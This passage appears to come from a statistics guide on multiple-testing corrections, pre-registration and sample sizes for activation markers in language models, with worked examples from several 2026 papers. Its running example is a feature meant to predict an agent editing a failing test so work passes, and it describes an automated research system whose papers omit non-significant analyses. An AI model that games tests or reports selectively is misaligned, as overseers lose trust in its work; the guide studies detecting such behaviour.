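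These results come from one small model on one task and concern a circuit rather than a marker, so the percentages don't measure how often a marker's AUC would change. But a marker researcher could easily copy the design, since reanalysing activations from a finished set of runs takes little compute. Reporting the AUC for every reasonable combination of layer, position and averaging rule would show readers whether the published value is typical or the highest of mostly poor results.

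### Words and activations in fifty runs

Dadfar (2026), in *When Models Examine Themselves*, tested whether the words a model uses about itself match what happens in its activations. Dadfar prompted Llama 3.1 70B to make 1,000 numbered observations of its own processing and to invent words for what it found. In 50 such runs, Dadfar counted words from several families, such as "loop", "recursive" and "circular", and calculated statistics of the activations at layer 5. One was autocorrelation, which measures how closely the size of the activation at each token follows the size at the token before. Runs with more "loop" words tended to have higher autocorrelation (r = 0.44, p = 0.002).

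Each run is correctly treated as one observation. The statistic and the word count cover the same text, so the result is an association within a run, not a forecast.

Dadfar describes nine tests as specified in advance. They cover six pairs, each made up of a word family and an activation statistic. Two pairs come from the ordinary Llama runs. Dadfar tested one of these again, along with a third pair, in runs with deliberately altered activations. The other three pairs come from a second model, Qwen 2.5-32B. Dadfar applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results, and all nine tests passed easily.

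The paper also discusses some pairs that are not among the nine. "Pulse" words correlated with slow oscillations in the activations at p = 0.038, but adjusting for text length raised this to 0.052. In Qwen, "resonance" words correlated with faster oscillations at p = 0.001, and the same adjustment removed the correlation entirely. A footnote mentions a possible link between "void" words and another statistic. Adding these three tests to the correction would change little.

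It is less clear how many other pairs Dadfar looked at. The paper lists five word families and six statistics for Llama, which make 30 pairs, and at least 15 more pairs for Qwen. If none of the 30 Llama pairs had a real association and the tests were independent, the chance that at least one would reach p = 0.002 is about 6%, which would make the "loop" result borderline. The three Qwen results have p-values below 0.0001 and would still be significant after correction for a search of this size. Dadfar acknowledges that the word families were not pre-registered but says they came from earlier work on other models. Elsewhere in the paper, Dadfar says the families were built from words in the open models' own runs. The words behind the two strongest Qwen results, "mirror" and "expand", are not among the earlier study's examples.

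The choice of layer is a smaller concern for Llama, because Dadfar chose layer 5 for its effect on the model's vocabulary, not for its correlations. The paper says that the same kind of sweep picked layer 8 for Qwen, but also that Dadfar ran no steering experiments on that model.

Dadfar's main control had the models use the same words about other things. Llama wrote 25 texts on subjects such as roller coasters and knitting, with about nine times as many "loop" words per run, and the correlation with autocorrelation was only 0.05. This is good evidence that the word doesn't raise autocorrelation wherever it appears. The same control showed that "surge" words accompany high peak activation in any kind of text, and Dadfar reports that result as not specific to self-examination.

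However, the control doesn't deal with the number of tests. If the original 0.44 were a fluke, we would also expect it to vanish in new texts. The control is also small, with 25 texts from only five subjects. Even if all 25 were independent, the 95% interval around 0.05 would run from about −0.35 to 0.44. The difference between the two correlations has a p-value of about 0.10, so the data don't establish that self-examination and description differ. The same calculation supports Dadfar on the two strongest Qwen pairs (p-values of about 0.002) but not on "resonance" (about 0.09).

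A second control tested ten ordinary words, including "the" and "system", against five statistics each. Of these 50 tests, 16 were significant, compared with 2.5 expected by chance. Most of the 16 involved the oscillation statistics, which grow with the length of the text, and Dadfar corrected those. But the word "pull" had a correlation of 0.40 with autocorrelation, and 50 runs are too few to distinguish that from 0.44. Dadfar discounts this result on the grounds that the word belongs to the method. The correlation could also arise because longer runs have higher autocorrelation and more of every word.

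Dadfar replies that the descriptive texts were longer and still showed no correlation. But a correlation depends on how much length varies from run to run, not on the average length. Adjusting the "loop" correlation for length would test this directly. Dadfar declines to do this because a model that examines itself more deeply also writes more. That may be true, but length could still explain the correlation.

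The Qwen runs are not a replication of the "loop" result either, since they concern different words and statistics. Fifty new Llama runs would be a much better test, with this one pair and an adjustment for length fixed beforehand.

### Counting tests that readers never see

AI systems that do research can run analyses much faster than a person. *OmniScientist* (Li, Fei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes a raw dataset, chooses a question, writes and runs the code, and produces a finished paper. Its instructions require it to count every test it ran and correct for that number, which is a stricter rule than many human researchers follow. A program checks that the count includes failed analyses, so the system can't make its correction milder by leaving them out.

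But the same program requires the system to move any non-significant analysis out of the paper and into a separate log unless it is the headline result, even if it tested the original hypothesis. Across 36 papers, Li and colleagues count 265 analyses in the text and 67 in the log, about a fifth of the total. In 26 of the 36 runs, the check returned the draft at least once because it still contained a non-significant analysis.

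The correction keeps the p-values valid, but the paper can still mislead anyone who doesn't also read the log. If a marker worked at one layer and failed at four others, the paper could report only the successful layer, with a properly corrected p-value and an AUC inflated by selection, and leave the four failures in the log, where few readers will look.

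## Holm's correction and the choice of a family

A researcher who tests twelve features on the ten repair jobs and reports the best one needs a stricter threshold than 0.05. The simplest solution, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each feature needs a p-value of 0.05 / 12 = 0.0042 or less. Each useless feature then has at most a 0.42% chance of a false positive, and the chance of any false positive among the twelve is at most 5%.

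In 1979 the Swedish statistician Sture Holm published a procedure with the same guarantee that finds everything the Bonferroni correction finds and sometimes more.

### The procedure

For m tests and a family-wise error rate of α, usually 0.05:

1. Sort the p-values from lowest to highest.
2. Compare the lowest with α / m, the second lowest with α / (m − 1), and so on. The threshold for the k-th lowest is α / (m − k + 1).
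3. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. Every result before it is significant, and it and all later ones are not.

Here are five invented features, tested on a larger batch of repair jobs.

| p-value | Holm's threshold | Bonferroni-adjusted p | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.0100 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.011 | 0.0125 | 0.055 | 0.044 |
| 0.020 | 0.0167 | 0.100 | 0.060 |
| 0.024 | 0.0250 | 0.120 | 0.060 |
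| 0.600 | 0.0500 | 1 | 0.600 |

Bonferroni uses a threshold of 0.01 for all five features and accepts only the first. Holm's procedure accepts the first two and stops at the third, so it does not accept the fourth, even though the fourth p-value is below its own threshold.

An adjusted p-value lets readers compare each result directly with 0.05. To calculate it, the researcher multiplies the k-th lowest p-value by m − k + 1. If the product is lower than an earlier one, the earlier one replaces it, and no adjusted value may exceed 1:

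adjusted p(k) = the largest of min(1, (m − j + 1) × p(j)) for j = 1, …, k

For the fourth feature, 0.024 × 2 is 0.048, but an adjusted p-value can't be smaller than the one before it. The third feature's is 0.020 × 3 = 0.060, so the fourth's is also 0.060.

### Why the tests need not be independent

To prove this, suppose m0 of the m markers are useless and the procedure declares at least one of them significant. Let k be the position in the sorted list of the first useless marker to pass. The k − 1 markers before it are all real. Since only m − m0 markers are real, k − 1 is at most m − m0, so m − k + 1 is at least m0.

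The useless marker passed its threshold, so its p-value is at most α / (m − k + 1), which is at most α / m0. A false positive can therefore occur only if at least one of the m0 useless markers has a p-value of α / m0 or less. Each has a p-value that low with probability at most α / m0. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the chance of a false positive is at most m0 × α / m0 = α.

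The last step holds however the events are related, so the procedure is safe for SAE features that tend to be active in the same runs. The proof also shows why the thresholds can become less strict. If the first marker to pass is real, one fewer marker could be a false positive. If it is useless, the family-wise error has already happened, and further false positives don't add to it.

However, the proof assumes that each p-value is valid on its own. If a researcher treats ten runs of one prompt as ten independent observations, Holm's correction won't repair the result.

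### Twelve categories of risk

In their study of the Italian model Minerva-7B, Davide and Collovà applied Holm's correction to twelve t-tests, one for each risk category. For each pair of prompts, they subtracted the margin on the harmless prompt from the margin on the risky one. A negative difference means the model's activations leaned further towards words of caution on the risky prompt. Each t-test checked whether the average difference in its category was zero.

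| Category | Pairs | Average difference | p-value | Multiplier | Holm-adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 20 | −1.10 | 0.0020 | 12 | 0.024 |
| Confidential information | 10 | −1.04 | 0.0029 | 11 | 0.032 |
| Copyright | 10 | −3.30 | 0.0177 | 10 | 0.177 |
| Sensitive personal data | 10 | −2.37 | 0.0406 | 9 | 0.365 |
| Harm awareness | 4 | −2.52 | 0.0600 | 8 | 0.480 |
| Conflicting instructions | 10 | −1.43 | 0.0866 | 7 | 0.606 |
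| Uncertain regulations | 10 | −1.43 | 0.1304 | 6 | 0.782 |
| Risk of hallucination | 10 | −0.44 | 0.1474 | 5 | 0.782 |
| Administrative impartiality | 10 | +0.52 | 0.2758 | 4 | 1 |
| Deception | 10 | −0.22 | 0.7365 | 3 | 1 |
| Conflict of interest | 10 | −0.07 | 0.8553 | 2 | 1 |
| Duty to give reasons | 10 | +0.04 | 0.9515 | 1 | 1 |

Four categories have an uncorrected p-value below 0.05, and two of them remain significant after Holm's correction. The Bonferroni correction would have given the same two, since both p-values are below its threshold of 0.0042. In their discussion of limitations, Davide and Collovà write "two categories survive correction, not six", but their table shows four categories below 0.05 before correction.

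The effects in the two categories that lost significance may still be real. If the model treated risky and harmless prompts alike in all twelve categories, there would be 0.6 false positives on average. Four or more would occur only about 0.2% of the time, assuming the tests are independent. Davide and Collovà reasonably call these two results suggestive.

Copyright, harm awareness and sensitive personal data did not survive the correction, although their average differences are all more than twice as large as either survivor's. Their values varied more from pair to pair or came from fewer pairs.

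Harm awareness is the extreme case, with the largest effect size but only four pairs. In one pair, a nurse asks which dose of a heart drug would kill an elderly patient or, in the harmless version, which dose is therapeutic. To pass Holm's first step with four pairs, the t statistic would have to exceed about 7.9, which requires an effect size of almost 4 instead of the observed 1.47. With ten pairs, the same average and standard deviation would have given a p-value of about 0.0012, the lowest in the table, although four pairs give only a rough estimate of the average and standard deviation. The corrected result is therefore weak evidence about this category, and six more pairs would have made the test much more informative.

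Even the two survivors show only that the margin differs between prompts, not that it predicts refusals.

### Other corrections

The Šidák correction replaces α / m with 1 − (1 − α)^(1/m). For twelve tests this raises the threshold from 0.00417 to 0.00427, a negligible gain. The correction can also fail when tests are negatively correlated. Hochberg's procedure uses Holm's thresholds but works down from the highest p-value. Once a result passes, the procedure declares it and all results with lower p-values significant. It would declare four of the five invented features significant because 0.024 is below 0.025. However, it is valid only for independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation.

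Unlike Holm's correction, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which Dadfar used, controls only the expected share of false positives among the significant results (the false discovery rate). The researcher finds the largest k for which the k-th lowest of the m p-values is at most k × α / m, then counts the k lowest as significant. For the five invented features, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, and four features pass, twice as many as with Holm's correction. On the Minerva data, the same two categories pass at the 5% level as with Holm's correction, and copyright also passes at the 10% level, with an adjusted p-value of 0.071.

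The right aim depends on how the results will be used. If a researcher searches a dictionary for features to test again on new runs, and twenty pass, one false positive among them does little harm. But if a paper's main claim rests on a single marker, that marker could be a false positive even if most of the other significant markers are real. The standard proof of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure also requires independent tests or a certain kind of positive dependence. To cover every kind of dependence, the researcher has to divide α by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which is about 3.1 for twelve tests.

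None of these methods uses the actual correlation between the markers. A permutation test of the maximum statistic does:

1. Shuffle the behaviour labels between runs, leaving each run's marker values together.
2. Calculate every marker's AUC and record the one furthest from 0.5.
3. Repeat this many times, or for every possible arrangement if there are few.
4. For each marker, the adjusted p-value is the share of arrangements in which the recorded AUC is at least as far from 0.5 as the marker's real one.

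The ten repair jobs allow only 210 arrangements. If one of twelve features separates the groups perfectly, its uncorrected p-value is 2 / 210. When all twelve features rank the runs very differently, up to 24 arrangements give at least one of them a perfect score, so the adjusted p-value can be as high as 24 / 210 = 0.114, the same as Holm's. If the features instead fall into three sets, and those in each set agree on which four runs rank highest and which four rank lowest, only six arrangements give a perfect score. The adjusted p-value is then 6 / 210 = 0.029, and the feature is significant. If all twelve features agree, the adjusted p-value is 2 / 210, the same as the uncorrected one.

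This makes the method useful for overlapping SAE features or for one probe at neighbouring layers. It still requires interchangeable labels, and if several runs share a prompt, the shuffling must preserve that grouping. An AUC of 0.75 can be much less likely by chance for a feature that is mostly zero than for one that is always active. When a study includes both kinds of feature, the researcher should record the lowest p-value in each shuffle instead of the most extreme AUC.

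### When the runs cannot meet the threshold

Corrections are harsher in small studies because a rank test on few runs can't produce very low p-values. For a family of m tests, Holm's procedure rejects no hypotheses unless the lowest p-value is at most 0.05 / m. The table gives the largest family in which perfect separation meets this threshold, assuming no ties.

| Group sizes | Smallest attainable p | Largest family |
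|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | 0.029 | 1 |
| 4 against 6 | 0.0095 | 5 |
| 5 against 5 | 0.0079 | 6 |
| 4 against 8 | 0.0040 | 12 |
| 6 against 6 | 0.0022 | 23 |
| 4 against 20 | 0.0002 | 265 |
| 10 against 10 | 0.00001 | 4,618 |
| 12 against 12 | 0.0000007 | 67,603 |

With five runs against five, Holm's procedure would accept none of seven features even if each separated the groups perfectly, because it has to allow for every possible dependence between them. In the worst case, at least one of seven useless features would separate the groups perfectly in 14 of the 252 arrangements, a chance of 5.6%, which is above the 5% limit. With four runs against four, the procedure would accept neither of two perfectly separating features.

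The researcher who tested twelve features on ten repair jobs therefore could not have found a significant result after Holm's correction. With two more runs that lacked the behaviour, a feature could have reached significance, but only if it separated the two groups perfectly.

In 1990 the biostatistician Robert Tarone proposed leaving out of the correction any test whose p-value cannot get low enough to reach the threshold, since such a test cannot produce a false positive. The researcher tries K = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each time counting the tests whose smallest attainable p-value is 0.05 / K or less, and stops at the first K where the count is no more than K. The tests counted at that K form the family, and the threshold for each is 0.05 / K.

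Suppose that four of the twelve features are active in all ten repair jobs and the other eight are active in only two jobs each. The four can reach a p-value of 0.0095, but the eight can't get below 0.13. For K = 1, 2 and 3, four features can reach the threshold, which is more than K. For K = 4 the threshold is 0.0125 and four features can still reach it, so the search stops. One of those four now passes if it separates the groups perfectly, whereas Bonferroni and Holm would both have required a p-value of 0.0042 or less.

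The researcher has to do this before looking at the labels. Bin Tareaf's minimum of three runs is a simpler version of the same idea. But Tarone's method doesn't help if all twelve features are active in every job. The count then stays at twelve up to K = 5 and drops to zero at K = 6, leaving nothing to test.

The researcher can also order the features by importance before seeing the data, then test them in that order, each at the full 5% level, and stop at the first that is not significant. This controls the family-wise error rate because the first useless feature in the list has at most a 5% chance of passing, and if it fails, the testing stops. Four runs against four are enough, as long as the most plausible feature comes first.

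Correction also raises the number of runs that a study needs, though less than one might fear. For a true AUC of 0.70, equal groups and 80% power, Noether's formula gives these totals for a marker that has to pass the first step:

| Tests in the family | Total runs needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 66 |
| 12 | 115 |
| 100 | 156 |
| 1,000 | 200 |
| 24,576 | 261 |

Going from one test to twelve adds 49 runs, while going from 1,000 tests to a dictionary of 24,576 adds only 61. If a researcher plans 66 runs for a single test and then performs twelve tests, power falls from 80% to about 48%. The formula relies on the normal approximation, which is less reliable at very strict thresholds, so the figures in the last rows are rough.

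### Which tests form a family

Every correction depends on m, the number of tests, and no formula determines which tests to count. Suppose Davide and Collovà had also read the twelve categories at a second set of layers in the Minerva study and found no lower p-values there. With 24 tests, sycophancy would remain significant (0.0020 × 24 = 0.048), but confidential information would not (0.0029 × 23 = 0.067). With 26 tests, neither would be significant.

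Smaller families have the opposite effect. Three of the categories (confidential information, copyright and sensitive personal data) concern protected information, so a researcher could reasonably treat them as a separate family. Their adjusted p-values would be 0.009, 0.035 and 0.041, all significant. Among the other nine categories, sycophancy would remain significant, with an adjusted p-value of 0.018. The same data would then give four significant results instead of two. The split would also raise the chance of at least one false positive in the whole study to as much as 10%, because Holm's correction would allow a 5% chance in each family.

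A useful rule is to group tests by the claim they would support. If researchers would report "we found a feature that predicts test editing" whichever feature succeeded, the family includes the tests of every feature, layer and averaging rule they tried. Tests that would support separate claims, such as one about refusals and one about sycophancy, can belong to separate families. If a claim requires every test to succeed, for example that a marker works in all three of the models studied, no correction is necessary, since one lucky result isn't enough. Researchers have to choose the families before they see the p-values, because afterwards they can nearly always find a reasonable grouping that keeps their favourite result significant.

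In *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*, Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) explain their families of tests clearly. They tested whether a model reasons in steps without being asked. They gave two versions of the small model Qwen3-4B each question with three prompts: one asking for step-by-step reasoning, one asking for only the answer, and a plain one. A score based on six measurements, such as the model's uncertainty about each next token, is positive when the model's behaviour on the plain prompt is closer to step-by-step reasoning than to answering directly. Only one of the six measurements comes from the model's activations, and it contributed little.

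Singh and colleagues ran 16 tests with 50 questions each, one for every combination of two models, four kinds of question and two hardware and software setups. They treat the tests as one family because the paper's main claims depend on them. Seven tests were significant before correction and six after Holm's correction. These six are all four tests on school mathematics problems and two of the four on yes-or-no questions.

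The seventh came from a control task, single-step arithmetic, where the score was supposed to be near zero. Its p-value rose from 0.046 to 0.461, which helped the researchers' case because a positive control would have counted against their method. Singh and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a non-significant control doesn't prove the score is zero. One p-value of 0.046 among eight control tests is unremarkable, since eight independent tests would produce at least one below 0.05 by chance about a third of the time. But all eight control scores are above zero, which suggests a small bias that no test-by-test correction would reveal, although the scores come from only two sets of questions and so aren't eight separate confirmations.

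Singh and colleagues put their robustness checks into separate families. In 24 of these tests they removed one measurement at a time, and all 24 survived Holm's correction. Separate families make the correction more lenient, but the six main results that survived it would also survive in a single family. The largest of their p-values is 0.0012, and even a Bonferroni correction over all 40 tests would raise it only to 0.048. In another check they tried all 63 combinations of the six measurements. On the mathematics problems, between 84% and 91% of the combinations were significant before correction, and between 65% and 84% after Holm's.

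*Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) uses a much larger family. It examines models trained on the gene activity of single cells. The models' attention weights measure how much a model draws on one gene when it processes another, and some biologists treat them as a map of which genes regulate which. Kendiukhov tested how well these weights predict which genes change when researchers switch one off. The weights reached an AUC of 0.70, while predictions from simple facts about each gene, such as how much its activity varies between cells, reached between 0.81 and 0.88.

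The paper contains 37 analyses with 153 entries in its list of tests, 95 of which have a p-value. Kendiukhov applied the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to all 95, and 63 remained significant. To check whether the choice of family mattered, Kendiukhov repeated the correction with all 153 entries and with only 27, one main test per analysis. Of 17 headline findings, 12 came out the same way under all three families.

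More marker studies should include a check like this, but the result needs careful reading. Five of the 17 findings depend on the choice of family. Some of the stable ones are null results, such as a comparison with p = 0.73, which no correction could have made significant. The family of 153 is also odd because 58 of its entries are descriptive results or intervals without p-values, so a correction can include them only if they are assigned p-values.

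The adjusted p-values also can't all come from one family of 95, because a single Benjamini-Hochberg correction never reverses the order of two results. In one row, a raw p-value of 0.002 becomes 0.011, while in another, 0.005 becomes 0.007. Recalculating them together might change the count of 63, but it would not change the paper's main comparisons, because their p-values are below one in a trillion.

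One exploratory result in the same paper shows that a false discovery rate correction can become less strict when the family grows. Kendiukhov compared nine genes known as master regulators with nine other regulatory genes and found average AUCs of 0.80 and 0.58 (p = 0.011). After correction over the 11 tests in that analysis, the difference wasn't significant (adjusted p = 0.12). Yet in the family of 95, a raw p-value of 0.012 is significant, because that family contains many strong results and each one raises the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold for the rest. A researcher could exploit this by adding tests that are certain to succeed. This wouldn't work with Holm's correction, because adding a test never lowers another test's adjusted p-value.

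Kendiukhov was right to use the smaller family. For 13 of the 18 genes, the AUC depended on the rank of a single target gene. Among the five genes with at least three targets, the difference had a p-value of 0.30.

### The case against routine adjustment

Some statisticians think researchers shouldn't routinely correct for multiple tests. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in 1990 that corrections assume chance explains everything in the data, which he considered a poor assumption about nature. He also argued that protecting against false positives this way hides real effects and penalises scientists for examining their data thoroughly. In 1998 Thomas Perneger added that the meaning of a result shouldn't depend on how many other tests the researcher ran. If it did, he argued, there would be no clear reason to limit the family to one paper rather than include every test the researcher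 ever runs. He recommended that researchers simply describe which tests they ran and why.

The first objection is weaker against Holm's procedure than it sounds. The proof above works for any mixture of real and useless markers, so it doesn't assume that all of them are useless. It is also quite realistic to expect that nearly all the features in a dictionary of millions have nothing to do with a given behaviour.

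Perneger's objection about the meaning of a result is sound when readers see every test. If a paper reports all twelve categories, a reader interested only in copyright can take 0.0177 as the evidence about copyright. The objection fails when the researcher reports only the best of the twelve.

Corrections do hide real effects, as the fall in power from 80% to 48% shows. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how the result will be used. If a lab intends to use a marker to decide when to stop an agent, a false marker gives it a useless alarm. If a researcher only wants candidates for another experiment, missing a real marker may be worse than including a false one. Researchers can serve both kinds of reader by printing uncorrected p-values next to the corrected ones, as Singh and colleagues do, so that anyone who disagrees with the choice of family can correct for a different one.

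In 2012 Andrew Gelman, Jennifer Hill and Masanao Yajima proposed an alternative that changes the estimates instead of the thresholds. A multilevel model treats the effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates them together. It pulls each estimate towards the average of all of them, and pulls harder when the estimate is imprecise:

new estimate = average + B × (old estimate − average)

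B is the variance of the true effects divided by the sum of that variance and the estimate's squared standard error. An extreme estimate from four pairs therefore moves much further than a precise one, which hardly moves.

For a large dictionary, shrinking the AUCs toward 0.5 can be as strict as any correction. With four runs against six, the AUCs of features that predict nothing have a standard deviation of 0.195 by chance. If the AUCs of a thousand features have a standard deviation of 0.20, real differences account for only about 5% of the variance. A feature with an AUC of 1 would then shrink to about 0.52.

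The Minerva data give the opposite result. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations gives an overall average difference of −0.82 and a standard deviation of about 0.61 for the true effects. Harm awareness has a standard error of 0.85, so B is 0.34 and its estimate moves from −2.52 to −1.40. Copyright moves from −3.30 to −1.38, while sycophancy barely changes. The 95% interval for harm awareness now runs from about −2.4 to −0.4, which excludes zero, whereas Holm's correction gave that category an adjusted p-value of 0.48.

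The two methods disagree because the multilevel model uses the other eleven categories as evidence about the twelfth, harm awareness. Most of them show extra caution on risky prompts, which shifts the model's estimate for harm awareness in the same direction. This is sensible if the categories are alike. But Davide and Collovà used a different list of words for each category, so the margins may not be on the same scale, and the rough calculation treats a standard deviation from four pairs as exact. The usual multilevel model also assumes that the effects follow a normal distribution. If three features out of ten thousand predict the behaviour and the rest do nothing, the model will shrink its estimates for those three almost to the average across all features.

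## Exploratory findings and pre-registered re-runs

Suppose the best of the twelve features on the ten repair jobs was labelled "taking shortcuts" and had an AUC of 22/24, or 0.917. Its exact p-value is 8 / 210 = 0.038, which Holm's correction raises to 0.46. In a large study, correcting for the whole search can be enough to support a finding without a re-run, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* corrected for all 24,576 features in its dictionary. Ten runs are too few for that. The feature may still predict the behaviour, and the researcher can find out by testing it alone on fresh runs.

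The search was exploratory because the researcher chose the feature by looking at the data. A test is confirmatory if the researcher fixed the marker, the analysis and the decision rule before seeing the data. A pre-registration is a dated, frozen record of those choices. Some papers use "confirmatory" differently. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) calls two of its 60 results confirmatory because they survived a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. But a correction accounts only for the tests researchers count, not for a layer or exclusion they chose after seeing a plot.

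### Why the old runs can't confirm the feature

A frozen plan that names "taking shortcuts" can't confirm the finding if the researcher applies it to the ten runs already collected. The result would again be an AUC of 0.917 and a p-value of 0.038, whether or not the feature predicts anything. A useless marker should fail a test at the 5% level at least 95% of the time, but here it would always pass. Switching to a different test doesn't solve the problem, because it would use the same values that made this feature the best of twelve.

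A feature that doesn't predict behaviour has at most a 5% chance of passing the test again on fresh runs, however many features the researcher searched before. A re-run of one feature therefore needs no correction for the other eleven. The new estimate also isn't inflated by picking the best result.

Part of the first batch can serve as fresh data if nobody has looked at it, but a study with ten runs has too few to set any aside.

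### New samples, new prompts and new models

The easiest re-run gives the agent the same ten jobs with new random seeds. This can show that the result wasn't due to chance in sampling, but only for these ten jobs. If the agent always edits the test in the same four jobs, a feature that responds only to the subject of those jobs will separate the groups again in every new batch. Repeating the jobs is more useful when some of them produce both outcomes.

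New jobs drawn at random from the same source can confirm that the feature predicts test editing by this agent on this kind of job. Jobs from another source, such as a different programming language, test a broader claim, but a failure on them is harder to interpret because the feature may still predict test editing on the original kind of job.

Retraining the agent from a new seed, or moving to another model, tests whether the result holds beyond one model. But a feature in one dictionary has no automatic counterpart in another, so the plan needs a rule for finding one. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of sign errors in mathematics, split each model's data into a discovery part and a held-out part. The researchers used the discovery part to choose layers and find a direction, then froze these choices, six predictions and the pass marks before running the held-out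 part. They tested the models in sequence and used what they learned from earlier ones to set pass marks for later ones. Success in several models would therefore confirm the procedure for finding a direction rather than any particular direction.

### A plan for the ten-run example

Here is a short plan for testing the feature on new repair jobs.

| Item | What the researcher writes down |
|---|---|
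| Claim | In this agent, higher activation of "taking shortcuts" predicts that it will edit the failing test. |
| History | The feature was the best of 12 on 10 jobs (AUC 0.917, uncorrected p = 0.038). The new test leaves those runs out. |
| Model and prompts | Exact model version, sampling settings, tools and full prompt text. |
| Marker | The feature's number in a named dictionary, and its layer. Average activation over all tokens up to the agent's first edit of any file. |
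| Behaviour | The agent changes the code of the failing test. Changing a settings file that the test reads doesn't count. |
| Labelling | Two people label each transcript separately, without seeing marker values. A third settles disagreements. |
| Unit | One run of one new job, drawn at random from the same source. No job appears twice. |
| Number of runs | At least 69 jobs, and more until each group has at least 28 runs, up to a limit of 200 jobs. |
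| Exclusions | Runs that crash before the first edit. A program removes them before anyone labels the rest. |
| Test and direction | Exact Mann-Whitney test, two-sided, at the 5% level. Only an AUC above 0.5 supports the claim. |
| Family | This one test, so no correction. |
| Decision rule | Confirmed if p is at most 0.05 and the AUC is above 0.5. Too weak to be useful if the 95% logit interval lies below 0.70. Otherwise inconclusive, including when the limit of 200 jobs comes first. |

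The entries on behaviour and exclusions matter because relabelling or dropping a single run was enough to make the original result for "tampering with tests" significant. Since one label can change the result, it also matters that labellers don't see the marker values. Someone who knows that a run has a high value may decide a borderline case in the feature's favour.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, proposes a template with several entries that plans for human experiments lack. Researchers must give the prompts word for word and the exact model version, because providers can change a model without changing its name. They must also decide in advance whether to exclude, retry or count a refused or malformed answer. If a language model assigns the labels, they fix its version and prompt as well. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro simulated 2,430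 versions of an experiment on anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to move towards a number mentioned beforehand. Depending on the version of the experiment, the models showed strong anchoring, none, or the reverse.

The decision rule should also cover disappointing results. With 28 runs in one group and 41 in the other, an observed AUC of about 0.64 or more would confirm the claim, and one of about 0.56 or less would rule out a true AUC of 0.70. Values in between would be inconclusive. A significant result in the wrong direction would count against the claim, and anyone proposing the opposite claim would need another re-run.

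### How many runs to plan

In the ten jobs, the agent edited the test four times. With that rate and the exploratory AUC of 0.917, Noether's formula gives

N = 7.85 / (12 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.417²) ≈ 16 runs

For an AUC of 0.70, the smallest that would make this marker worth having, the sample-size formula gives 69 jobs. If that is the true AUC, a re-run of 16 jobs has only about 27% power. If the true AUC is 0.917, a re-run of 69 jobs is almost certain to succeed but uses about 53 more jobs than it needs. The extra jobs take some computing time, whereas a false failure might end work on a useful marker. A researcher who could use a marker with an AUC of 0.65 would need 122 jobs.

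The editing rate is also uncertain, since four cases in ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The plan therefore sets a minimum size for each group. Continuing until both groups reach that minimum doesn't produce extra false positives, because the decision to stop depends only on the labels, which nobody has yet compared with the marker.

Searching on ten jobs and confirming on 69 takes 79 jobs, whereas testing all twelve features on a single batch, with a correction, would take about 120 for the same power. But a search on ten jobs often picks the wrong feature. If one of twelve independent features has a true AUC of 0.70 and the others have no predictive value, the predictive one ranks first only about one time in five, by a rough calculation. If only the top-ranked feature is re-tested and it fails, the other eleven remain untested. It can therefore be better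 to re-test the top three with Holm's correction, which raises the re-run from 69 jobs to about 91.

### Adding runs until the result is significant

Checking the p-value after every few jobs and stopping once it falls below 0.05 raises the false-positive rate, because a useless marker can pass at any of the checks. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a statistics textbook chapter, five equally spaced checks raise the rate from 5% to 14.2%, and a hundred raise it to 37.4%. The rate rises more slowly than it would for independent tests, because each check includes all the earlier data. Even testing just twice, after half the runs and again at the end, gives a false positive about 8% of the time without a correction.

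Planned checks with stricter thresholds avoid the problem. The Pocock correction uses the same threshold at every check, 0.0294 for two checks and 0.0221 for three. The O'Brien-Fleming correction is very strict early on and close to the usual threshold at the end, with thresholds of about 0.0005, 0.014 and 0.045 for three checks. It suits a researcher who mainly wants to catch problems early, while Pocock's is better for stopping early if the effect is large. In the chapter's example of Pocock's method, with two checks and 90% power, the maximum number of observations is 10% higher than in a study with one test. But if the effect is as large as planned, the average number is 22% lower, because the study often stops halfway.

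Both methods fix the timing of the checks. An alpha spending function, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, instead fixes how much of the 5% the researcher may use by the time a given share of the data is in. The researcher can then check after 26 jobs instead of 23 and recalculate the threshold, as long as the results so far didn't influence the timing. Medical statisticians have long recommended planning such checks in advance. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* recounts McPherson's finding that ten unadjusted checks raise the false positive rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each check brings it back to 5%.

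### Pooling the old runs with the new ones

Including the first ten runs in the analysis of a 69-job re-run would bias it towards confirming the feature, because those are the runs that made the feature look good. If the feature is useless, the fresh runs alone will wrongly confirm it about 2.5% of the time, since only one direction counts as confirmation. Adding the ten old runs raises this to roughly 10%. With a re-run of only 16 jobs, adding them would raise it to about 20%, because they would make up a larger share of the total.

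A report can show the old and new results side by side, but the decision should rest on the new result. Researchers who combine them can at least repeat the test without the pilot. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), a study of how to grade automatic descriptions of neurons, began with 40 neurons and then pre-registered an extension to 400. One of its later pre-registered checks excluded the pilot. Pooling is harmless if researchers specified the feature and scheduled the checks in a plan before the first run, because the first ten runs are then the first stage of a sequential study.

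### A sealed test, and one that never took place

Sion searched a model's activations for the path it had not taken, testing and redesigning the experiment over several rounds. In each symbolic world, Gemma-4-31B-it had to choose action A or B, each of which led along its own branch to a reward. The probe read the activations just before the answer and tried to identify the second state on the branch the model did not choose. The target was originally the last state on that branch, but in 300 trial worlds that state always had the lowest reward printed in the prompt. A program could have found it by reading one number, so Sion changed the target.

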